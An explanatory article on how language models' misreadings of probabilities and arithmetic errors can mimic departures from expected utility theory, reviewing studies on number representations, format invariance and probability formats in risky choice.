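# Number errors and apparent violations of expected utility in language models

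## Expected utility, and how a misreading can look like a preference

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of consistent choice between options whose results depend on chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if they assigned each possible result a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility. Economists and psychologists have tested the theory on people ever since, usually with gambles for money, and have found that people depart from it in regular ways.

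Researchers now give the same gambles to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and some models' choices also depart from the theory. A model that misreads the numbers, combines them incorrectly or writes down a different answer from the one it reached can make the same choices as a model with an unusual attitude to risk. A departure from the theory is therefore not enough to show that a model dislikes risk, say, or overrates certainty.

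### Two choices between $3,000 and $4,000

A *lottery* is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. A sure sum is a lottery with a single outcome. Most of what follows uses one example, which has two choices. The first is between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, with nothing otherwise. The second is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, again with nothing otherwise.

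The *expected value* of a lottery is the sum of each payoff times its probability. In the first choice, the gamble has an expected value of 0.8 × $4,000 = $3,200, and the alternative is a sure $3,000. In the second, the $4,000 option has an expected value of $800 and the $3,000 option has one of $750. A *risk-neutral* chooser values every lottery at its expected value, so chooses the $4,000 option both times.

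Most people do not choose consistently. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 experiments, only 20% of participants took the $4,000 gamble in the first choice, but 65% took it in the second (figures reproduced in Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, 2024).

Expected utility theory allows a chooser to prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, even though the gamble's expected value is $3,200, because the chooser can value money in any way. *Expected utility* is calculated like expected value, but with utilities, written u, in place of dollars. If u rises more and more slowly as the amounts grow, the chooser will be cautious. Suppose u is the square root of the dollar amount. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.8 × √4,000 ≈ 50.6 and the sure sum's is √3,000 ≈ 54.8, so the chooser takes the sure sum. The *certainty equivalent* of a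 lottery is the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good. For this gamble it is $2,560, and the $640 difference from the expected value measures the chooser's caution in dollars.

What the theory forbids is the switch. Set u($0) at zero. Taking the sure $3,000 in the first choice means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Multiply both sides by 0.25 and the result is

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000),

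so the 25% chance of $3,000 must also beat the 20% chance of $4,000. The square-root chooser duly sticks with the $3,000 option (13.7 against 12.6). Nobandegani and colleagues do the algebra for any common factor. If k multiplies both winning probabilities, the $4,000 option leads the $3,000 option by k × [0.8 × u(4,000) − u(3,000)], and a positive k can change the size of that lead but never its sign. No utility function, however odd, yields the sure $3,000 first and the 20% chance of $4,000 second.

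This reversal is called the *common-ratio pattern*, and it violates the *independence* axiom. If a chooser prefers lottery L to lottery M, independence requires the same preference when each is offered with probability α and a third lottery N is given otherwise. Here L is the sure $3,000, M is the 80% gamble, N pays nothing and α is 25%. Since 25% of 80% is 20%, the resulting gambles are the two options of the second choice. Three times in four, the chooser gets N whichever gamble they picked, so their preference between L and M matters only in the remaining case, where they face the first choice again.

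When Nobandegani and colleagues gave both choices to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, it took the $4,000 option each time. It calculated the four expected values and chose accordingly, though it noted that a risk-averse chooser might prefer the certain sum. These choices satisfy expected utility, because maximising expected value is the special case in which u is a straight line. One pair of answers from a model that old is weak evidence about current models, but it does show that when a model chooses by calculation, its choice depends on getting the numbers right.

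### The same choices from a misreading

A risk-neutral chooser that misreads 80% as 70% values an 80% chance of $4,000 at 0.7 × $4,000 = $2,800, so it takes the sure $3,000. In the second choice, it reads both probabilities correctly and picks a 20% chance of $4,000, worth $800 on average, over a 25% chance of $3,000, worth $750. An observer who sees only these two answers would find the textbook common-ratio pattern, even though the chooser has no preference for certainty and violates no axiom on the lotteries it thinks it faces.

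A smaller misreading would produce the same two answers, as long as the chooser reads the 80% as less than 75%. An arithmetic error can produce them too, as when a chooser reads 80% correctly but calculates 0.8 × 4,000 as 2,800. A chooser that answers partly at random will also sometimes give them.

Errors can also look like ordinary preferences. Suppose the chooser gets every probability right but misreads $4,000 as $3,500. It then compares expected values of $2,800 and $3,000 in the first choice and $700 and $750 in the second, and takes the $3,000 option in both. Those answers are consistent with expected utility and look like mild risk aversion, so a researcher who checked only for consistency would record a risk preference that does not exist.

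### Where a decision can fail

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, offer a way to sort these cases. They are economists writing about people, but their scheme fits any chooser. A decision starts with characterization, in which the chooser recognises the options and works out what each could lead to. It also needs judgment, which is the chooser's criteria for ranking the possible consequences, and optimization, which is finding and picking the option that does best by those criteria.

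In their notation, the right choice is the option x from the available set X that maximises u(F(· | x)). F(· | x) is the probability distribution over the consequences of choosing x, and u is the chooser's true objective. This use of u is broader than the one above, since it covers both expected utility and rival criteria. A chooser may consider the wrong options, use a false distribution G in place of F, or pursue another objective v in place of u. It may also get all of these right and still fail to find the maximum.

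Reading 80% as 70% is a case of G in place of F, or more plainly a "comprehension failure". Getting the multiplication wrong is a failure of optimization, or "calculation failure". A chooser may also know that the chance is 80%, be able to do the sum, and still want the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the long shot at $4,000 in the second. This chooser understands the options and searches among them correctly, but its objective is not expected utility.

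Only the objective concerns values. If the agent that misread the figure is told that it is 80%, it switches to the gamble, but its objective is still to make as much money as possible on average. The same is true of the agent that multiplied wrongly once its sum is corrected. The agent that prefers certainty already had the right figure and the right sum, so neither correction changes its answer, and only a different objective would.

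Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove an objective wrong. Their example is the complaint that people drink too much sugar because they give too little weight to health. A critic might show that drinkers never think about their health, hold false beliefs about sugar, or misjudge how illness would affect their lives, but these are all failures to understand consequences. If someone understands the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, the critic has no further facts to show that they are wrong. The same applies to the common-ratio pattern. If a model understood both choices and calculated correctly, its reversal would still violate expected utility, but calling the reversal a mistake would require a separate argument that the model ought to obey the theory.

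In practice, the failures are harder to separate. A chooser may knowingly use a simplified picture of its options as a shortcut in optimization, and so end up with false beliefs about consequences. Shortcuts can also hide a preference. Bernheim and colleagues describe a risk-averse chooser who finds it laborious to apply its own attitude to risk, so it maximises expected value when little is at stake and looks risk-neutral. This case is relevant to language models, for which writing out the expected-value sum is very familiar. A faulty process can also reach the right option by luck, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the steps before it were sound.

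### What choices cannot reveal

The trouble with the misreader and the lover of certainty is a general one, and a little notation makes it exact. Let r(p) be the probability that a chooser takes in when the question states p, and let w(q) be the weight that it gives to a probability it has read as q. A lottery that pays x with stated probability p, and otherwise nothing, then has the value

V = w(r(p)) × u(x).

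An accurate reader has r(p) = p, and an expected-utility chooser has w(q) = q. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, assumes accurate reading but allows *probability weighting*, where w(q) differs from q so that small probabilities count for more than their stated value and large ones for less.

The formula's predictions about choices depend on r and w only through the combination c(p) = w(r(p)). An observer may therefore be able to recover c from choices, but cannot recover r and w separately. For any other reading function r\* that is continuous, strictly increasing and runs from 0 to 1, we can define w\*(q) as c evaluated at the stated probability that r\* turns into q. Then w\*(r\*(p)) = c(p) for every p, so the new pair predicts exactly the same choices as the old one, and no number of further choices of the same kind would distinguish them.

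A worked case shows what this means in numbers. The log-odds of a probability p are log[p/(1 − p)], which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Suppose that c compresses log-odds with a slope of 0.6 around a fixed point of 40%:

log[c/(1 − c)] = 0.6 × log[p/(1 − p)] + 0.4 × log[0.4/0.6].

At 5%, the log-odds are −2.94. Multiplying by the slope gives −1.77, and subtracting 0.16 for the second term gives −1.93, which converts back to about 12.7%. The same calculation applies to other probabilities, except 0% and 100%, which don't change.

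| Stated probability | 5% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After compression | 12.7% | 27.0% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 66.1% | 83.3% |

With the table's values and money valued at face value, the first gamble is worth about 0.661 × $4,000 = $2,646, less than the sure $3,000. In the second choice, the $4,000 option is worth about $1,081 and the $3,000 option about $916. This is the common-ratio pattern again, but here a smooth rule that treats all probabilities alike produces it.

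The table could describe reading errors, prospect-theory weights, or a mixture of the two. If it describes reading errors, the chooser misreads 5% as 12.7% and is otherwise risk-neutral. If it describes prospect-theory weights, the chooser knows that the chance is 5% but gives it a weight of 12.7%. The distortion could also be split evenly between reading and weighting. If each compresses log-odds with a slope of about 0.775 around the same fixed point, the chooser reads 5% as 8.5% and then gives that 8.5% a weight of 12.7%. All three accounts predict the same choice between any two such lotteries.

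Research on people allows for both kinds of explanation. Wakker's *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief* (2004) describes the one based on preference. A person who gives a .001 chance a decision weight of .01 need not have overestimated the chance tenfold, and may only have let it weigh heavily in the decision. But Wakker also thinks the flat middle of the typical weighting curve, where people respond too little to changes in probability, points to perceptual and cognitive limits that operate before people consider value.

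*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) derives the entire curve from such limits. In its model, the brain encodes a probability as a noisy signal, then makes the best estimate it can from that signal and its prior expectations. If the encoding follows log-odds and the prior treats all probabilities as equally likely, the average estimate exceeds the true p by roughly 2σ²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where σ is the (small) amount of noise. This error is positive below 50% and negative above, so the model predicts that people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones, without assuming any attitude to risk.

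Part of their evidence comes from 86 people who judged what percentage of the dots in a display had a given colour. The judgments showed the S-shaped bias even though the task involved no gamble. This is good support for the reading account when people have to estimate a proportion by eye. It applies less readily to language models, because a prompt states "80%" and the model doesn't have to estimate it. A model could still handle the number imprecisely, but the dot task doesn't show whether it does.

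In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3-4B, a small language model, choices between sure sums and gambles. They inferred certainty equivalents and fitted the probability weighting curve w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α], whose two parameters control its bend and height. With the model's written reasoning switched on, the curve was close to a straight line. When they prompted the model to be fearful, the curve sagged so far that even high stated probabilities got a low weight. The paper describes the curve in one place as the way a chooser over- or under-perceives probabilities, and elsewhere treats it as part of an analysis of how emotion shifts preferences. We can't tell from the fit alone which description is right.

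A straight line is more informative than a bent one. If c(p) = p, either reading and weighting both leave the number alone or they distort it in exactly opposite directions, which would be a strange coincidence. A straight line is therefore evidence that the reading is accurate and the weighting is neutral, whereas a bent one doesn't show which is at fault. In the fearful case, the model's reasoning can also help. In the paper's illustration of the method, the model observes that expected value favours the gamble, then refuses it because the user wants a show of fear. A model that reasons like that has read the odds correctly and is following an instruction.

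Even c is less certain than it looks. Tak and colleagues also allow utility to be curved, with u(x) = x^ρ. The certainty equivalent of a gamble with a single prize G is then G × exp[−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α], which depends on β and ρ only through their ratio. Someone with square-root utility who takes probabilities at face value is indifferent between the gamble and p²G in cash, as is someone with linear utility who squares every probability. Separating these two cases requires lotteries with at least two non-zero prizes, or an assumption about utility.

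### The expected-utility test in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested expected utility without common-ratio pairs. They used 500 short descriptions of states of the world, ranging from the gift of a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions at a time and told it to answer with only the letter of the one it preferred. Each pair appeared in both orders, ten times in most experiments, and they used the counts to estimate the probability that the model would choose one description over the other.

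A statistical model then assigned to every outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², such that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and variances of 1, the model should pick the better one about 76% of the time.

Lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, are compared with other options in the same way, and each gets its own fitted utility, U(L). Expected utility requires U(L) in this example to equal the probability-weighted average of the fitted utilities of $100 and $0. The researchers measured the mean absolute gap between the two values across lotteries. In a set of 23 models, up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (both from 2024), more capable models had smaller gaps. The same trend held for "implicit" lotteries, which mention an uncertain event such as an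 election but give no probabilities. For these, the gap had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models adhere more closely to expected utility. That is a fair description of the fitted utilities, but it is harder to tell whether it describes the models' preferences, because a gap between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility can have several causes. Suppose $0 has utility 0, $100 has utility 1, and a fifty-fifty lottery between them has a fitted utility of 0.4, where the theory requires 0.5. The model may have treated the 50% as a lower probability. It may have understood the 50% but given it less weight, as a cautious chooser might. It may have combined the probabilities and utilities incorrectly, since the one-letter answer format left no room for written working. Or the estimate may be off,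 because a limited number of inconsistent answers determines a utility only roughly. With implicit lotteries, the model may also have mistaken beliefs about the event.

A gap could also appear in a model that maximises expected utility perfectly, because the fitted utilities may be spaced differently from those in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. The spacing of the fitted utilities depends on how often the model's choice between the same options varies, while the theory derives spacing from choices among lotteries.

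The trend with capability does not distinguish between these explanations. More capable models may well have more coherent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues believe, but they are also likely to handle numbers better and answer more steadily, and any of these improvements would narrow the gap. An absolute error also discards direction, so a model that undervalues every risky option can get the same score as one that errs evenly in both directions. Signed gaps, sorted by stated probability, would at least distinguish a regular bend from scatter, but a regular bend is c(p) again, which combines the same two components. As with the weighting curve, the good result is the informative one, because a very small gap is hard to get unless reading, weighting and arithmetic are all roughly correct.

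### Observations that can separate the causes

To separate r from w, a researcher needs more than extra choices of the same kind, and the most direct addition is to ask for the probability. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, had people evaluate bets on events such as games in the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and, separately, judge how likely those events were. The judgments give r, and lotteries with known odds give w. Bernheim and colleagues do something similar for stated odds by having participants fill in a table of each option's chances and prizes. Both methods assume that the probability a chooser reports is the one it used to choose. This is a strong assumption for a language model, which can copy "80%" from the prompt regardless of how it used the number when it chose.

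Wakker measures belief from choices alone. He finds the known probability at which a chooser is indifferent between winning a prize with that probability and winning the same prize if some uncertain event happens. The weighting function w applies to both sides and cancels, leaving a measure of belief in the event. The method assumes that the chooser understands the known probability, so it can detect a difference between two ways of writing one number but not an error that affects all stated numbers alike. If a model treats "4 chances in 5" as equivalent to "74%", its attitude to risk cannot be the reason, because the same w applies to whatever probability the model takes from each phrase.

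Researchers can also remove the risk by making the options sure sums that the chooser has to calculate. One answer is then correct, and a wrong answer can't express a taste for safety, provided the chooser has understood that nothing is at risk. Researchers disagree about how much these riskless versions reveal about choices between the original lotteries. A milder intervention keeps the lottery but supplies the missing information, by restating the 80% or printing the expected value next to each option. If the choice then changes, an error probably explains the original choice, although a printed expected value may also hint that the chooser should maximise it.

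If a model writes out its reasoning, as GPT-4 did, the text shows which numbers it used, assuming the text reflects how the model decided. Repeating the questions separates a stable tendency from random variation. The simplest check is to ask both choosers from the $3,000 and $4,000 example whether 80% is more than 75%, which involves no preference. The chooser that prefers certainty has no reason to get this wrong, while the misreader will answer no if it reads the number as it did before.

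## How well models read and compare numbers

To weigh an 80% chance of winning money against a sure sum, a model first has to read the numbers. Researchers have tested this step separately with questions whose answers don't depend on attitudes to risk, such as which of two numbers is larger.

### From digits to an internal size

A language model receives a number as pieces of text, or *tokens*, rather than as a quantity. A program called a tokenizer cuts all text, including numbers, into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The pieces differ between models, as Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show in *1,729 vs. १७२९*. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts 922,436.38 into 922, 436 and 38, with the punctuation marks as separate tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's separates every digit.

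In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) uses tokens to explain the well-known mistake of saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The tokens after the decimal point are 11 and 9, and 11 is the larger integer. The first choice between $3,000 and $4,000 could cause the same mistake, because a risk-neutral chooser has to recognize that 80% is more than 75%, the ratio of the two amounts. Written as decimals, these are 0.8 and 0.75, and 75 is a larger integer than 8. Ni's explanation is plausible, though the survey doesn't test it by changing a model's tokenizer. Writing 0.8 as 0.80 would avoid the problem in any case.

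Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which the model's layers update as they process the text. The list at a given layer is called a hidden state. To find out whether a hidden state h contains a number's size, researchers train a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the list's entries plus a constant:

estimate = w · h + b.

Researchers fit the formula's parameters, w and b, on examples with known answers, then test the formula on new ones. The model doesn't change. If such a simple formula recovers a number's size, the hidden state must contain that size in an accessible form.

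In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes to estimate the logarithm of each number in a text. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best probe had a median error of 2.3% on short artificial questions and 19% on scientific papers. Misreading the 80% would reverse that first choice only if the error were more than about 6%, so the precision on short questions would usually be good enough, but the precision on scientific papers would not. However, a probe's error is only a rough guide to the model's own error, because a better probe might extract more.

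Other probes extract more. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built theirs from sine waves because the internal values for successive integers rise and fall in regular cycles. In most of their tests on six models, the probe picked out the exact integer from 1,000 candidates more than 90% of the time. When a number spans several tokens, the last token also encodes the earlier ones, reliably up to about three tokens. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) also reports that wave-based probes recover integers better than linear ones, and concludes that models don't encode numbers linearly. These findings need not conflict with those of Yuchi and colleagues, since a hidden state can hold a rough size in one form and the exact digits in another.

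The waves alone are weak evidence that a model represents numbers in a usable way. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found cycles of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. One older type of network had a stronger cycle of 10 than a modern one trained on the same data, but a linear probe could not use that stronger cycle to identify a number's last digit.

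### Comparing numbers across notations

Yuchi and colleagues also asked models which of two numbers was larger. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models were always right. A harder test used 1,600 pairs in which one number was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Each model saw one worked example before it answered. GPT-4.1 got 94.2% right and GPT-4.1-mini 92.1%, while seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 50% (chance) and 70%. Probes on these seven models, trained to identify the larger number, were right at least 93% of the time.

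| Accuracy on mixed notation (%) | Probe | Model's answers | Answers after training | Answers after training with probe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Average of all seven | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

The gap between the first two columns is large, but the comparison favours the probe, which learned from 8,000 labelled pairs while the model saw a single example. Some models also seem to have misunderstood the task. Llama-2 and Mistral nearly always gave the second number, whatever its size. The researchers suspected that these models were copying the position of the correct answer in the worked example. When they swapped the example's two numbers, Llama-2 switched to the first number. Most of the gap disappeared once the models had trained on the same 8,000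 pairs as the probes.

The last column gives the results of an experiment by Yuchi and colleagues, who tested whether a better internal comparison produces better answers. They repeated the training with an extra penalty whenever a probe on a late layer got the comparison wrong. Average accuracy rose by another 3.2 points, although Llama-3.1 got slightly worse. This is consistent with a causal link, but the penalty also trains the model further on which number is larger, and that extra training could explain the gain. Štefánik and colleagues intervened more directly by pushing hidden states towards the pattern for the correct result while a model was answering. This fixed up to 30% of its multiplication errors and 42% of its division errors. Their evidence is stronger, but it concerns the results of calculations, not the numbers a model reads.

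Errors were most common when the two numbers were close. Even with five worked examples, the small models were near chance on pairs within about 7% of each other, which is roughly the relative difference between 80% and 75%. The two GPT-4.1 models got 75–85% of these pairs right. The study used no probabilities, however, and gambles rarely involve scientific notation.

Units are a closer parallel, since a percent sign rescales a number much as "cm" does. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models behaved more as if they added up two clues, which side had the larger numeral and which had the larger unit, than as if they converted both lengths to a common scale. For one Qwen model on close pairs, the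 two clues explained 76% of the variation in its preference, while the true difference in length explained 2%. A model that treats percentages this way could wrongly judge 20% to be larger than 0.25 because 20 is the larger numeral. Sasaki and colleagues did not test that case.

### The same problem in equivalent forms

Format invariance means giving the same answer when a number is written in an exactly equivalent form. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested it with 3,600 short word problems about lengths, volumes and speeds. A program generated each problem with an exact answer, then rewrote its numbers as fractions, percentages, words, scientific notation or smaller units wherever the conversion was exact. This gave 8,600 prompts, with 1,000 matched pairs for each kind of change.

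The five systems were Qwen3.5-4B, two compressed versions of Qwen3.5-9B, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and Mistral Small 4. Only GPT-OSS had its reasoning mode on, at a low setting. Accuracy ranged from .969 to .996 on the standard form of the problems, and from .848 to .981 when a problem counted as correct only if the system got every form of it right.

| System | Standard form | Every form right | Loss from percentages (points) | Loss from fractions (points) |
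|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .993 | .963 | −0.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | .995 | .942 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | .995 | .935 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | .996 | .981 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Small 4 | .969 | .848 | 0.2 | 9.3 |

Using percentages instead of decimals made little difference on average, which is reassuring for gambles, where percentages are the usual format. But Mistral solved 44 problems only with the decimal and 42 only with the percentage, so its correctness differed between formats on 86 of 1,000 problems even though its overall accuracy barely changed. Some of that may be random variation, since Mistral also changed one answer out of ten when Atta-Duncan repeated identical prompts.

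The Qwen and Mistral systems scored 6 to 9 points lower with fractions, while GPT-OSS's score did not drop. GPT-OSS's reasoning mode could explain the difference, but it is also a different model with a higher limit on answer length. The drops may not be reading errors, because every problem also required a calculation. A model may read 3/4 correctly but make more mistakes multiplying by it than by 0.75.

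Mistral's largest loss, 28 points, was on problems involving units. When asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it multiplied correctly but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. Of its 301 errors on these problems, 265 were off by an exact power of ten.

The largest apparent failures, on problems in scientific notation, came mostly from scoring errors. The first scoring gave the five systems accuracies between .005 and .347. The instructions asked for a number without specifying a format, and the parser, the program that read the answers, accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10⁴. After Atta-Duncan corrected for this and a few other formatting differences, accuracy rose to between .886 and .996. Of the 4,260 apparent failures across the five systems, 4,017 (94%) were correct answers that the parser had rejected. Most of the rest were Qwen answers that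 reached the length limit.

### Recognising a number and using it

Reddy and colleagues separately tested two abilities that the equivalent-forms problems combine, reading numbers and calculating with them. They wrote 336 sums in 20 scripts besides the familiar digits, such as Devanagari, in which 1,729 is १७२९. Four large models converted numbers from these scripts into ordinary digits with average accuracies between 77% and 92%. When the same models did sums in the scripts, their accuracy fell by 66–87% on average.

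Devanagari is the clearest case, because all four models converted every test number correctly. Yet in a statistical analysis of three of them, using Devanagari digits instead of ordinary ones cut the odds of a correct sum to about a seventh. Adding a table of matching digits to the prompt helped more than any other change the researchers tried. So the models could identify the numbers, but often failed to apply the conversion when adding unless the prompt included it.

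When models had to answer in the punctuation style they were given, they did best with the American style (922,436.38) and worst with one common in Europe (922.436,38). Most did fairly well when any style was accepted, so part of the difficulty was in writing the number rather than reading it.

Reddy and colleagues found lower accuracy in writing systems that needed more tokens per digit, and they suspect that splitting numbers into single digits contributed to Gemini's poor results. But Ni recommends single-digit tokens because they make place value consistent. Neither compares two models that differ only in their tokenizer, so neither can settle whether single-digit tokens help or hurt.

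### Small models and frontier models

The worst results above come from small models that answer immediately, often on unusual notation. Frontier models do much better. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all of the models were perfect at finding the largest or smallest number in a list, sorting, and choosing the interval that contains a number. The models that answered without much reasoning had trouble with multiplication and division but not with comparison.

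Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, and found that all three did better on tasks such as comparing and converting numbers than on procedures such as arithmetic. Ni ran Gemini 3 once with minimal reasoning and once with a lot. On numbers longer than the usual range, more reasoning raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%, with gains of 29 points on procedures and 9 on reading and comparison. On numbers of ordinary length, it lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4% and used 21 times as many tokens.

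Ni concludes that reasoning can't repair a number that the tokenizer has split badly. This seems too strong, because a model can rewrite 0.8 as 0.80 and then use the new tokens. But the results suggest that reasoning helps mainly with calculation.

Models have more trouble reading and comparing numbers in long contexts. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked earlier models to find and compare values in lists thousands of tokens long, and even Llama-3.1-405B, a very large open model, found the right value 45% of the time. A choice between two gambles has only a handful of numbers. A misread number is an unlikely explanation for a frontier model's choice if the numbers appear as ordinary percentages, but it is a serious possibility for a small model that faces mixed formats and has to answer immediately.

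### Restating, ranking and converting probabilities

The simplest control is to ask the model to restate the chance of each prize. This reveals when a model overlooks a number or attaches it to the wrong option, for example by saying the $4,000 prize has a 25% chance in the second choice.

Ranking numbers requires some grasp of their size. The most useful pairs to test are close together and near the point where the choice should change. For a risk-neutral chooser, that point is 75% in the first choice and 18.75% in the second, so the pairs are 80% against 75% and 20% against 18.75%. A model that can't rank these pairs can't be relied on to get the choices right. Each pair should appear in both orders, because a model like Llama-2 that always picks one position could otherwise score anything from 0% to 100%. If the experiment mixes number formats, the pairs should mix them too.

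A ranking test can't detect a misreading that keeps probabilities in the right order. The compression rule from the previous section, for example, turns 80% into 66.1% and 75% into 62.2%. A model that reads probabilities this way ranks every pair correctly but still takes the sure $3,000. Asking how many wins to expect in 35 plays with an 80% chance of winning can expose the misreading, because the right answer is 28 and the compressed reading gives 23. But this question also requires multiplication, so a wrong answer could be a calculation error.

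Conversion tests check whether the model connects different forms of one number, such as 80%, 0.8 and 4/5. Given the fraction results, each form is worth testing separately. A stricter test is a round trip, in which the model converts a number to another form and back. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) does this with probability words. When both forms are exact, it's best to score each step, because opposite errors can cancel out. The scoring should also accept any equivalent answer, or the parser problem will return.

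Different answers to equivalent forms of a question are a poor reason to discard the question automatically. Atta-Duncan had the five systems answer each problem in three equivalent forms and took the majority answer. The answers differed between forms in 122 of 1,200 cases, but the majority answer was right in 121 of those.

A correct restatement shows that the model can find the number and copy it, which requires no sense of its size. The models that converted Devanagari digits perfectly and then failed at sums are direct evidence that a model can transcribe numbers it can't calculate with. The copy may also differ from the number that guided the choice, as any reported probability may. A model that fails a check may still have had the information when it chose, since probes in Yuchi and colleagues' study found the right comparison inside models that gave the wrong answer.

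## Percentages, frequencies, odds and words in risky choices

A prompt can state the same chance of winning in several ways, and a model that handles "80%" well may still make errors with "4 to 1". The table shows different ways to state the two chances of winning $4,000 in the main example.

| Format | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 80% | 20% |
| Decimal | 0.8 | 0.2 |
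| Fraction | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Frequency | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Odds in favour | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Complement | 20% chance of nothing | 80% chance of nothing |
| Word | likely | unlikely |

The first six rows are exactly equivalent, although the complement is equivalent only because each gamble has two possible results. Format invariance therefore requires the same choice in all six. A word such as "likely", however, covers a range of probabilities, so the reader has to settle on one.

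Atta-Duncan's word problems had correct answers in every format, but a choice between gambles usually has no correct answer. Researchers can therefore see only whether a new format changes the choice.

### Formats that people find difficult

Some people struggle to rank even simple risks. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites research in which 20% of German and American participants could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. When the options were 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, almost 30% could not answer.

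People reading fractions and frequencies are also prone to *denominator neglect*, paying too much attention to the top number and too little to the bottom one. They may see 10/100 as larger than 1/10, or think that 9/11 (82%) is smaller than 10/13 (77%). Someone who does this might prefer a 10 in 60 chance of $4,000 to a 1 in 5 chance, even though the first is worth $667 on average and the second $800.

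In other problems, frequencies help. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, uses a puzzle written for schoolchildren. Someone has hidden a card, and 90% of the time it is next to the cat. The cat says that the card is somewhere else. It lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the card is next to the cat after all:

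(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.27 ≈ 67%.

Many people get such problems wrong because they overlook the 90%, an error known as *base-rate neglect*. Counting cases makes the 90% harder to overlook. In 100 hidings, the card is next to the cat 90 times, and the cat denies it 18 of those times. The card is elsewhere 10 times, and the cat truthfully says so 9 times. The card is therefore next to the cat in 18 of the 27 denials. Such counts are called *natural frequencies*, and *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes them as a known remedy for the error. Araya cites a study in which children in the fourth to sixth grades could not solve such problems with probabilities. With natural frequencies, the sixth graders did as well as adults given probabilities.

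The benefit of natural frequencies comes from keeping the base rate inside the counts, so it shouldn't extend to a gamble with a single stated chance, where "8 in 10" is just another way to write 80%. They could help with a two-stage gamble, such as a 25% chance of getting to play for $4,000 at 80%. Out of 100 plays, 25 reach the second stage and 20 of those win, which makes the overall 20% chance easy to see.

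It is unclear whether models need this help. Araya found that reasoning models did not count cases unless the prompt suggested it, and then did so inconsistently. But Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to Bayes' rule with percentages. The models had to judge which of two hospital workers was the doctor after learning that one had performed surgery. This took almost no calculation because they nearly always put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at zero.

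### Odds

Odds compare the chance of winning with the chance of losing, so odds of a to b in favour mean a probability of a/(a + b). Odds of 1 to 5 mean one win for every five losses, or one win in six plays. "1 to 5" is easy to confuse with "1 in 5".

Suppose the second choice offers $4,000 at odds of 1 to 5 in favour. The probability is 1/6, so the expected value is $667. The 25% chance of $3,000 is still worth $750, so a risk-neutral chooser takes it. A chooser that misreads the odds as 1 in 5 values the $4,000 option at $800 and takes that instead. An observer would probably conclude that it likes long shots or gives small probabilities too much weight.

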